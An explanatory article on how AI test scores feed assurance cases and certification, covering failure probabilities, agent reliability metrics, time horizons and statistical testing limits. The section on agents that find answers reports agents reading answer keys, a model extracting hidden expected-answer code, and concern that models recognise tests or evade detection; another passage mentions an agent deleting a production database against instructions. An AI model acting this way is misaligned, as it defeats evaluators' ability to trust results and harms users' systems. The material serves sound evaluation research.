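# How measured AI reliability becomes a certified safety claim: assurance cases and their evidence

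## Reliability, safety, assurance cases and certification

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Developers in nuclear power, aviation and automated driving write safety cases to show a regulator, or their own board, why a system is safe enough to use. These systems increasingly contain AI components that learned their behaviour from data. The most readily available evidence for such a component is a test score, the share of test inputs for which its output was correct. A test score alone does not establish that a system is safe, so the assurance case has to supply the reasoning and further evidence that connect the score to a safety claim.

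Suppose a driverless shuttle bus has a camera and an AI component that classifies traffic lights, and the component classified 999 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. An authority can certify almost nothing about the shuttle from that number alone, because it measures how one version of the software performed on one set of pictures. The authority has to decide about a vehicle on a road, where the mix of pictures differs and some mistakes matter far more than others.

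### From a score to a failure probability

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, over a stated number of uses or hours in stated conditions. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives an example that shows why the conditions matter. A driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, but the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

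For equipment that acts on separate occasions, engineers usually state reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carry the idea over to classifiers. They define the probability of misclassification per random input, λ, as

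$$\lambda = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

where x is one possible input out of the whole set 𝒳, I(x) equals 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the operational profile: how often each kind of input occurs in real use. So λ is the component's errors, weighted by how often the road produces the inputs that cause them.

The weighting can change the overall error rate a lot. Suppose the component misreads 1 in 2,000 ordinary pictures but 1 in 20 with a low sun behind the light. If 1% of the test pictures have a low sun, the overall error rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the same software runs on a bus that drives west every evening, with a low sun in 20% of its pictures, the rate is about 1 in 100.

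The definition also assumes that successive inputs are independent. But a camera approaching a traffic light takes dozens of nearly identical pictures, and a component that misreads one will probably misread the next. Testers therefore do better to count approaches to the light rather than individual pictures.

Even if they did that, with one picture from each of 1,000 approaches in the right proportions, they would still have only a sample. If the true failure probability were 1 in 200, a run of 1,000 tests would produce one error or none about 4 times in 100. The single observed error therefore supports the claim "fewer than 1 failure in 200" with a little over 95% confidence. For "fewer than 1 in 1,000", which is what most people would infer from the score, the same calculation gives about 26%. Confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, not the failure probability stated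 in the claim, and a complete result includes both.

### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Even if we knew λ exactly, we would not know whether the shuttle is safe. Leveson gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example of a reliable but unsafe system. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software took these signals to mean the craft had landed, as its requirements specified, and shut down the descent engines, causing the craft to crash. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

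A system can also be unreliable but safe. Suppose a shuttle's component often mistakes green lights for red, making the shuttle stop at junctions unnecessarily. On a quiet road at low speed, the shuttle is safe because these errors put it into a harmless state, which engineers call failing safe. On a fast road with a lorry close behind, the same error could kill someone. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction, classing a red light labelled green as a safety-critical error and the other errors as affecting only performance.

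Safety concerns hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm, such as a shuttle entering a junction against a red light. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, which she treats as a property of the whole system. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) takes the milder position that safety is meaningful mainly for a system, though some measurable properties of components are relevant to it. Dong and colleagues go further and use "safety" and "reliability" interchangeably when they consider only safety-relevant failures. The statistics are the same in that case, but someone first has to work out which failures are relevant. A count of component failures would have missed the Mars Polar Lander's problem, because no component failed.

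The system around a component can also catch its errors. A second sensor might check the classifier and fail to flag 10% of its errors (the miss rate). The shuttle might then stop and hand each flagged case to a remote operator (escalation). If the operator gets every one of those right, the error rate falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. This is the residual error rate, the rate of errors left after detection and escalation. The calculation is wrong if low sun blinds both sensors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason, and a miss rate measured in ordinary weather does not account for it.

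### The parts of an assurance case

According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 requires an assurance case to support a top-level claim with systematic argumentation, underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. The shuttle's test result makes a small case of this kind. The last two columns give each part's name in the two most popular notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

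| Part | In the shuttle's case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 of the classifier errs on fewer than 1 in 200 approaches to a traffic light (95% confidence) | Goal | Claim |
| Context | Route 7, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h, with this model of camera | Context | "Other" node |
| Argument | If the true rate were 1 in 200 or worse, so few errors would turn up less than 5 times in 100 | Strategy | Argument |
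| Evidence | Test report: 1 error in 1,000 approaches | Solution | Evidence |
| Assumptions | The test approaches are independent and match the operational profile; the answer key is right; the tested software is the software on the bus | Assumption | Side claim |

The claim is modest, since a shuttle that passes 200 traffic lights a day could misread nearly one a day and still satisfy it. The assurance case for the whole vehicle would use it as one branch of a larger tree of argument, alongside claims about the brakes, the second sensor and the remote operator.

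Both notations represent that tree as a diagram, with the top-level claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules for GSN. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simpler, related notation. CAE allows five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent one, making it more precise, calculating it, and supporting it directly with evidence. Near the top of their case, Dong and colleagues replace "acceptably safe", which is too vague to test, with "meets all the safety requirements". This step needs a side claim that a system which meets those requirements is safe enough.

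Much of the work in an assurance case goes into supporting its side claims. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) start with a report that a system "passed N tests". They find this useless as stated, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so they change it to N successive failure-free demands with no other failures. The test could still be worthless if the oracle, which judges each output right or wrong, is unsound, if the test procedure is unsound, or if the testers ran different software from the version in service. The case therefore needs evidence that none of these problems occurred and that there are no other threats to the test.

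A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. For the shuttle, it might be the discovery that the testers took all their pictures in July. The test report would still be accurate and the arithmetic correct, but the discovery would cast doubt on the assumption about the operational profile, and therefore on the claim. A worked example in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) quantifies this effect by lowering belief in one assumption from full to partial to none. Confidence in the top-level goal falls at each step.

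### Where safety cases come from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of the safety case to British nuclear regulation in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a developer could follow every rule without thinking through the safety of its own system. The offshore oil industry adopted the safety case after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988.

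The term "safety case" is older than the requirement that it contain an argument. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the requirement to explain how the design and the tests combine to make a system safe dates to the 1970s. They date the practice of organising that explanation around claims to the 1990s, when GSN and CAE appeared. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, has grown since 2024.

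### What a certificate decides

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that the evidence for a given version and use meets set criteria. Buhl and colleagues describe the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and someone with authority, often a regulator, decides. The review is independent if the reviewers do not depend on the developer for the outcome.

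A certificate for the shuttle would cover only version 4.2 of its software, but software changes over time, and evidence for one version can lose its weight after an update. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that has validated its oracle extensively, but against the previous version of the system, whose requirements have since changed slightly. Evidence has weight only if it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The old results would look just as good whether or not the oracle can judge the changed requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby give them zero weight for the new version. Updating a learned component raises the same problem for its test score, because retraining can change its answers on inputs that no one meant to affect.

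Some cases have an expiry condition for this reason. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a frontier AI model that leaves one margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and another for additional training. Once the model passes those margins, the developer has to prepare a new case. Feakins and colleagues go further. They see a safety case as a document that runs from the start of development to decommissioning, and they criticize much of the work on frontier AI for starting only when the model is finished.

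The use needs to be defined just as precisely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a top-level claim that identifies the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk, and for an output that states which changes require revalidation. For example, the use would be "driving Route 7 in daylight" rather than just "urban driving".

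Countries and industries use different criteria to decide whether a system is safe enough. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. In British practice, developers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would take unreasonable cost and effort. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses the British criterion and a numerical target as two separate lines of argument in one assurance case. A shuttle could meet one of these criteria and fail another on the same test results, so passengers learn very little from a certificate that doesn't state which criteria were used.

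### Three ways a probability enters a case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) draws on Bloomfield and Rushby to distinguish three places where a probability can appear.

A probability in an assurance case can be part of the claim itself, as in "errs on fewer than 1 in 200 approaches". This is called an internal probability, and the argument has to justify the number.

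Confidence in an assurance case can be external, meaning a judgement about the argument as a whole. The claim itself may then be unqualified ("the shuttle is acceptably safe on Route 7"), and the reviewer asks how likely it is that the argument establishes it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past forecasts of sun were wrong 1 time in 20, and that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can have 95% confidence in this one. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather.

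One case can contain both, and they are easy to confuse. The 95% in the shuttle's claim covers only sampling error in a sample of 1,000. It doesn't cover the chance that the answer key was wrong or that the pictures all came from July. If a reviewer puts those doubts at 10%, adding them to the 5% from sampling leaves 85% confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept adding doubts this way as a cautious rule. Small doubts accumulate quickly. In a fragment with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall.

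A developer can trade the probability stated in a claim against the external probability, which is the confidence that the claim is true. Stronger claims are harder to support, so confidence in them is lower. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of safety integrity levels, which run from 1 (low) to 4 (high). An assessor who is 90% confident that a system reaches level 3 might, with some further modelling, be 99% confident that it is better than level 2. They advise anyone whose real aim is to argue for a number to put it inside the claim and build the case to justify it. They place little trust in the absolute value of an external probability after it has been propagated through a large argument, and recommend using it mainly to compare versions of a case or find the weakest part.

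Finally, a probability can enter indirectly, through a standard. The developer shows conformity with a standard such as ISO 26262 for car electronics or DO-178C for aircraft software, and the standard links the rigour of the work to the level of risk. The developer's case then need not derive the probability, but its claim about risk depends on that link being correct. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, which leaves its developers to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

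## Laboratory tests: what is measured when AI reliability is measured

Developers of frontier AI have no safety standard to follow, so they rely heavily on laboratory tests. A typical test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The developer runs it once and reports the share of tasks the model got right.

Many AI products are now agents, in which a language model carries out a task in many steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a booking database. Anyone certifying an agent has to ask whether it would succeed again on the same task and whether it would finish a long one, and an average success rate is not enough to answer either question.

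### Why an average is not reliability

Suppose an airline's agent handles refund requests and has a 90% chance of getting any request right on any run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it gets the same request right eight times out of eight is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

Errors accumulate in the same way within one long task. An agent with a 99% success rate per step gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To finish 99% of such tasks without a mistake, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Agents sometimes notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success on tasks that allow repairs.

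The same 90% average could also come from an agent that always gets nine kinds of request right and always gets an equally common tenth kind wrong. This agent would succeed in all eight of eight runs on 90% of requests. For any other agent with a 90% average, that share is between 43% and 90%, depending on how far its failures concentrate on particular requests. The difference matters to the airline because it can send the tenth kind of request to its staff if the failures are predictable, but it can't tell which requests to send if the agent fails at random.

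Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all k runs succeed and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. For the randomly failing agent, pass^8 is 43% and pass@8 is practically 100%. The pass@8 figure is a fair measure of what the agent can do, but a customer gets only one run.

Real agents show both patterns. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on each software task in a set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

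### Twelve metrics in place of one

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Princeton University, is the most systematic attempt so far to measure what the average leaves out. The group surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge their systems, and drew from the survey four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics. They call the whole set "reliability", using the word more broadly than engineers do.

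| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats, reworded the instructions | Share of the original accuracy that survived each change |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
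| Safety | Had another language model search each run for broken rules | Share of tasks with no violation; severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the refund example. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An earlier preprint used a formula that overestimated the spread between runs, so the score for every task with mixed results fell below zero and the researchers' software raised it to 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three. Princeton's public results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction and credits four readers with spotting the mistake. The preprint's scores of 30% to 75% come from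 the faulty formula. The corrected scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The researchers measured robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. In the fault test, for example, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or server error. In the rewording test, they used a language model to rewrite each request the way a hurried customer might type it, with abbreviations and typos.

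An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it got wrong. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. On the tracker, the most accurate agent succeeded on 80% of tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, while the highest discrimination score was 0.75. An airline that used the most accurate agent's confidence to decide which cases to escalate would be choosing almost at random.

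The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, on a scale up to 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the most severe consequences, scores 0.99. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with the mildest consequences gets the same score, though a safety case would have to treat the two very differently.

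### How much reliability has improved

The published version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026; the preprint covered 14. The tracker also lists 15 models, none released later than those in the paper, so it has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra and other newer models. The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database.

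Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. In the tracker's figures, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Some of that contrast comes from the scales. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, because failing the same task every time counts as consistent, and 0.92 for robustness, because it had little accuracy to lose. The researchers designed the metrics so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them, which makes a gain of 0.18 on one scale hard to compare with a gain of 63 percentage points on the other. The 0.87 is an average of different quantities, so it can't serve as a probability in an assurance case.

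The separate metrics are more informative. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and violations became rarer, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many became less accurate when the researchers reworded the request. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

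Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make a model reliable, since a model that is always right is trivially consistent, but current agents are far from that. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They acknowledge that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, though they present this as a guess.

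They also argue that their metrics could have given warning of well-known failures, such as when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The connection is plausible, but they drew it in hindsight, without testing the agent.

### What happens when the required success rate rises

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) relates a model's reliability to the length of the task. It defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against that time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. They measure task difficulty in human working time, and the model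 itself usually works several times faster.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how much the required success rate affects the length of task a model can complete. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Raising the required rate from 50% to 80% thus shortens the estimated task length by a factor of almost eleven.

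Both success rates are far below what a certificate would need. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and continuing it from those two points gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. This figure is an extrapolation far beyond the two published points and should not be read as a measurement, but it shows how sharply the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, so the length of task that systems can complete reliably may increase quickly, but an assessor still has to certify a system at its present level.

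The estimates are also becoming less certain at the top end. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR has little evidence for setting an upper limit.

### Test tasks and real tasks

To turn any of these scores into a probability of failure on demand, an assessor has to weight the errors by the operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a general-purpose agent has no such profile. It may meet any web page, tool or instruction, so it has no fixed mix of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. They offer their metrics as a working substitute until researchers agree on better definitions. A certificate would therefore have to cover a much narrower use, such as handling refunds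 at one airline, where the log of past requests can supply the profile.

An agent's success rate depends heavily on its mix of tasks, as figures from OpenAI's own research staff show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If one team's tasks were 80% monitoring and 20% serving code, and another team's were the reverse, the same agent would succeed on about 68% of the first team's tasks and 36% of the second's. A benchmark average would give the wrong success rate for both teams.

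Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. METR's are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on work that called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work and none met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them top its index of general capability.

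Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. For certification, the companies' records are a better kind of evidence than benchmarks because they come from real use. But they describe each company's own work, and staff choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, staff may give them harder tasks, which would hold down the recorded success rate.

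### Wrong answers in the answer key

Errors in the answer key can distort a test's results even when it has the right mix of tasks. Other researchers had checked the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench and found faults in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on these 26 tasks. Calibration also improved, because an agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

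Much smaller faults in a test can still undermine a strong claim. Suppose a developer wants to show that a component fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and tests it on 10,000 items, 1% of which have a wrong answer key. A perfect component would appear to make 100 errors, and one that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses would appear to make about 110. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know the number of wrong keys to within a few, and with that knowledge would presumably have corrected them already.

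The developer could have experts re-examine every item on which the component and the key disagree. This is practical with 110 items and would remove most of the false errors. It would miss items on which the component and the key are wrong in the same way, which are quite likely if the component learned from data labelled by the same people who labelled the key. So the experts also need to check a sample of the agreements, and that sample has to be large to support a claim of one in 1,000.

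### Mistakes by the grader

In many tests, a program or another AI model marks the answers. τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the correct one, which leaves little room for argument about the outcome. But an agent that skips the identity check and then changes the right booking would still pass. To catch such cases, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the record of each run and judge whether the agent had broken a rule. They list this dependence on an AI judge as a limitation of the study.

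A grader's false alarms distort the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. If a component fails once in 1,000 uses and the grader wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, it will report about 11 failures per 1,000, of which one is real. People can check those 11, but missed failures are harder to find because nobody looks at the answers that passed. A miss rate of 10% would lower the measured failure rate only slightly if the misses were random. If the grader always missed the same dangerous kind of failure, the test results would not show it, however many items the developer added.

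### Agents that find the answers or recognise the test

Agents can reach the right answer without doing the task. When the Princeton group audited the software around its GAIA tests, it found that the agent had access to a folder containing the correct answers. In many runs, the agent had looked the answer up on a website that hosts a copy of the benchmark. Both routes would raise a score without making the agent any better at a customer's task, and the group blocked them for the final version of the paper.

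OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a more extreme case. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, defining cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, and METR considered none of the values reliable.

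Unlike cheating, a model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it may leave no trace. The Princeton group found that some file paths it gave the agent contained the benchmark's name, which was enough to reveal that the task was a test. The group removed the name but did not measure whether its presence had affected the agent's behaviour.

This possibility mainly weakens good results. A model that always follows the rules and one that follows them only when it recognises a test would both produce a clean test record, so the record carries no weight, in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, for deciding between them. METR raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, they might have learned to evade detection. More tests that the model can recognise would not resolve the doubt. Testers would need tasks that the model cannot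 distinguish from ordinary use, or records from ordinary use.

### Which version the testers tested

A certificate for an agent has to specify the version of the scaffold as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its steps. In the GAIA tests, the agent failed every task involving one type of spreadsheet file because the scaffold lacked a piece of software. The benchmark counted these as the agent's failures, but they disappeared when the researchers repaired the scaffold without changing the model. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark and warn that another could give quite different results.

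For models that allow it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how the model chooses its words. Results could still differ between runs because of small rounding differences, which depend on what else the provider's computers are doing. A certificate that names only the model and the scaffold does not account for this variation.

Tests also change from one version to the next. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks and new infrastructure. The estimates changed somewhat, though most stayed within their earlier margins of error. METR left out 19 models it had measured before, some of them because their developers had withdrawn them from public use and nobody outside those companies could run the test again.

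## Statistical theory: how much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Even if the testers have dealt with all these problems, their result comes from a sample, and how strong a claim it supports depends on how many tests they ran.

### The failure-free test rule

The simplest case is a run of tests without a single failure. If a component fails with probability p on each use, it passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse component is even less likely to pass them all. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the testers need a run so long that a component with failure probability p would get through it with probability 1 − C at most:

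$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.001 and C = 95%, this gives 2,995 tests. At 95% confidence, the number is roughly 3/p when p is small, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The shuttle passes 200 traffic lights a day, so it would need 15 days without an error to support a claim of fewer than 1 error per 1,000 lights.

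Benchmarks for AI agents are far too small for claims of this kind. Demonstrating the Princeton group's threshold of 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised work would require about 3,000 to 300,000 tasks without a failure. A perfect score on the 165 GAIA tasks would support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 56, and a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks would support a claim of fewer than 1 in 9. Running each task five times adds little, because the extra runs repeat the same 26 requests and don't test how the agent handles others.

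A single failure makes the claim considerably more expensive. The testers now have to count both ways in which a component with failure probability p could do this well, with no failures or with exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 1-C$$

For the same claim at 95% confidence, n rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. With two failures it rises to about 6,300.

The testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan for 2,995 tests but carry on to 4,740 after seeing one failure, hoping to see no more, a component that fails 1 time in 1,000 has two chances to pass. It will pass about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92%, not 95%. If the developer repairs the fault, the count restarts at zero because the earlier tests were of a different version.

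To have a good chance of passing the test, the component must also be much more reliable than the claim requires. A component that fails 1 time in 3,000 satisfies "fewer than 1 in 1,000", but it has only a 37% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure probability would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation take the place of tests. If it fails at a constant rate of r per hour, it survives T hours with probability e^(−rT), and the shortcut becomes T = 3/r. A claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, the figure aviation uses for its most serious failures, therefore requires about three billion failure-free hours. That is 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night. The same arithmetic gives the mileage an automated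 vehicle would need.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for a way around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that there was none. They considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

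Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models, which use the history of past repairs to predict the reliability of the latest version. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over six stages of debugging. They fitted a curve to these figures and extended it. The program would reach the required reliability after its developers had removed 23 bugs, but the last would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve held that far.

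Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams could each write a version of the program, and the system could take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the versions fail independently, at least two fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour, even though the testers only had to measure failure rates of one in a million inputs.

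The result holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the same three versions could give a system with a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. Programmers may well make the same mistake in the same difficult part of a specification. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, they found that versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

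Testing also can't show that the versions in a highly reliable system fail independently at the level the claim needs, although it can show that they don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran the system for a century would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

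### What could supplement the tests

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a Bayesian route. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about a system's failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, and then watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it survives another s hours is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rs}\, t e^{-rt}\, dr = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

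so after 10,000 good hours there is an even chance of a failure in the next 10,000. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the assessor would need to have watched for a billion hours. An assessor could only reach that figure sooner by starting with a strong belief that the system was already very reliable, and would have to justify the belief with something other than the test.

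Evidence of reliability could also come from the quality of the development process, experience with similar systems, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence could support a stronger claim than testing alone, but not one strong enough to reach the ultra-high levels. Butler and Finelli thought it likely that engineers would use redundant software in life-critical systems because of its intuitive appeal. At those levels, however, engineers would have to choose between redundancy and formal verification by extrapolation or by reasoning that no experiment could check.

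Both papers are about what anyone could know before a system went into service, and neither shows that such systems are unsafe. Strigini (2025) observed in a workshop talk that airliners with computerised controls have been remarkably safe. He also recalled that Littlewood had asked in the 1980s how a requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flights had turned into a claim that the aircraft met it. In Strigini's experience, writing out the probabilistic argument can show that a claim is outlandish but that a similar one is provable, usually after the people making it have made it more modest and found evidence they had not known they needed.

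Testing can often support more modest claims. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two safety systems that can shut down the reactor. The target failure probability per demand was 1 in 1,000 for the software-based primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary system. Under the failure-free rule, 99% confidence that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 simulated emergencies, a large but possible number.

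A protection system like this is easier to test because demands on it are rare. Butler and Finelli calculated that even their own extreme requirement would take only 16 days of testing if the system received one input a month and testers could run a test every tenth of a second. They did not pursue this case because the systems they cared about, such as flight controls, receive ten or more inputs every second.

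Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. He concluded that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and that a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

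### Conservative Bayesian inference

The failure-free rule does not account for what people knew about the software before the test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence in the classical sense means that software worse than the claimed bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. People often read it as a 95% chance that the software meets the bound, but that chance can be very different from 95%.

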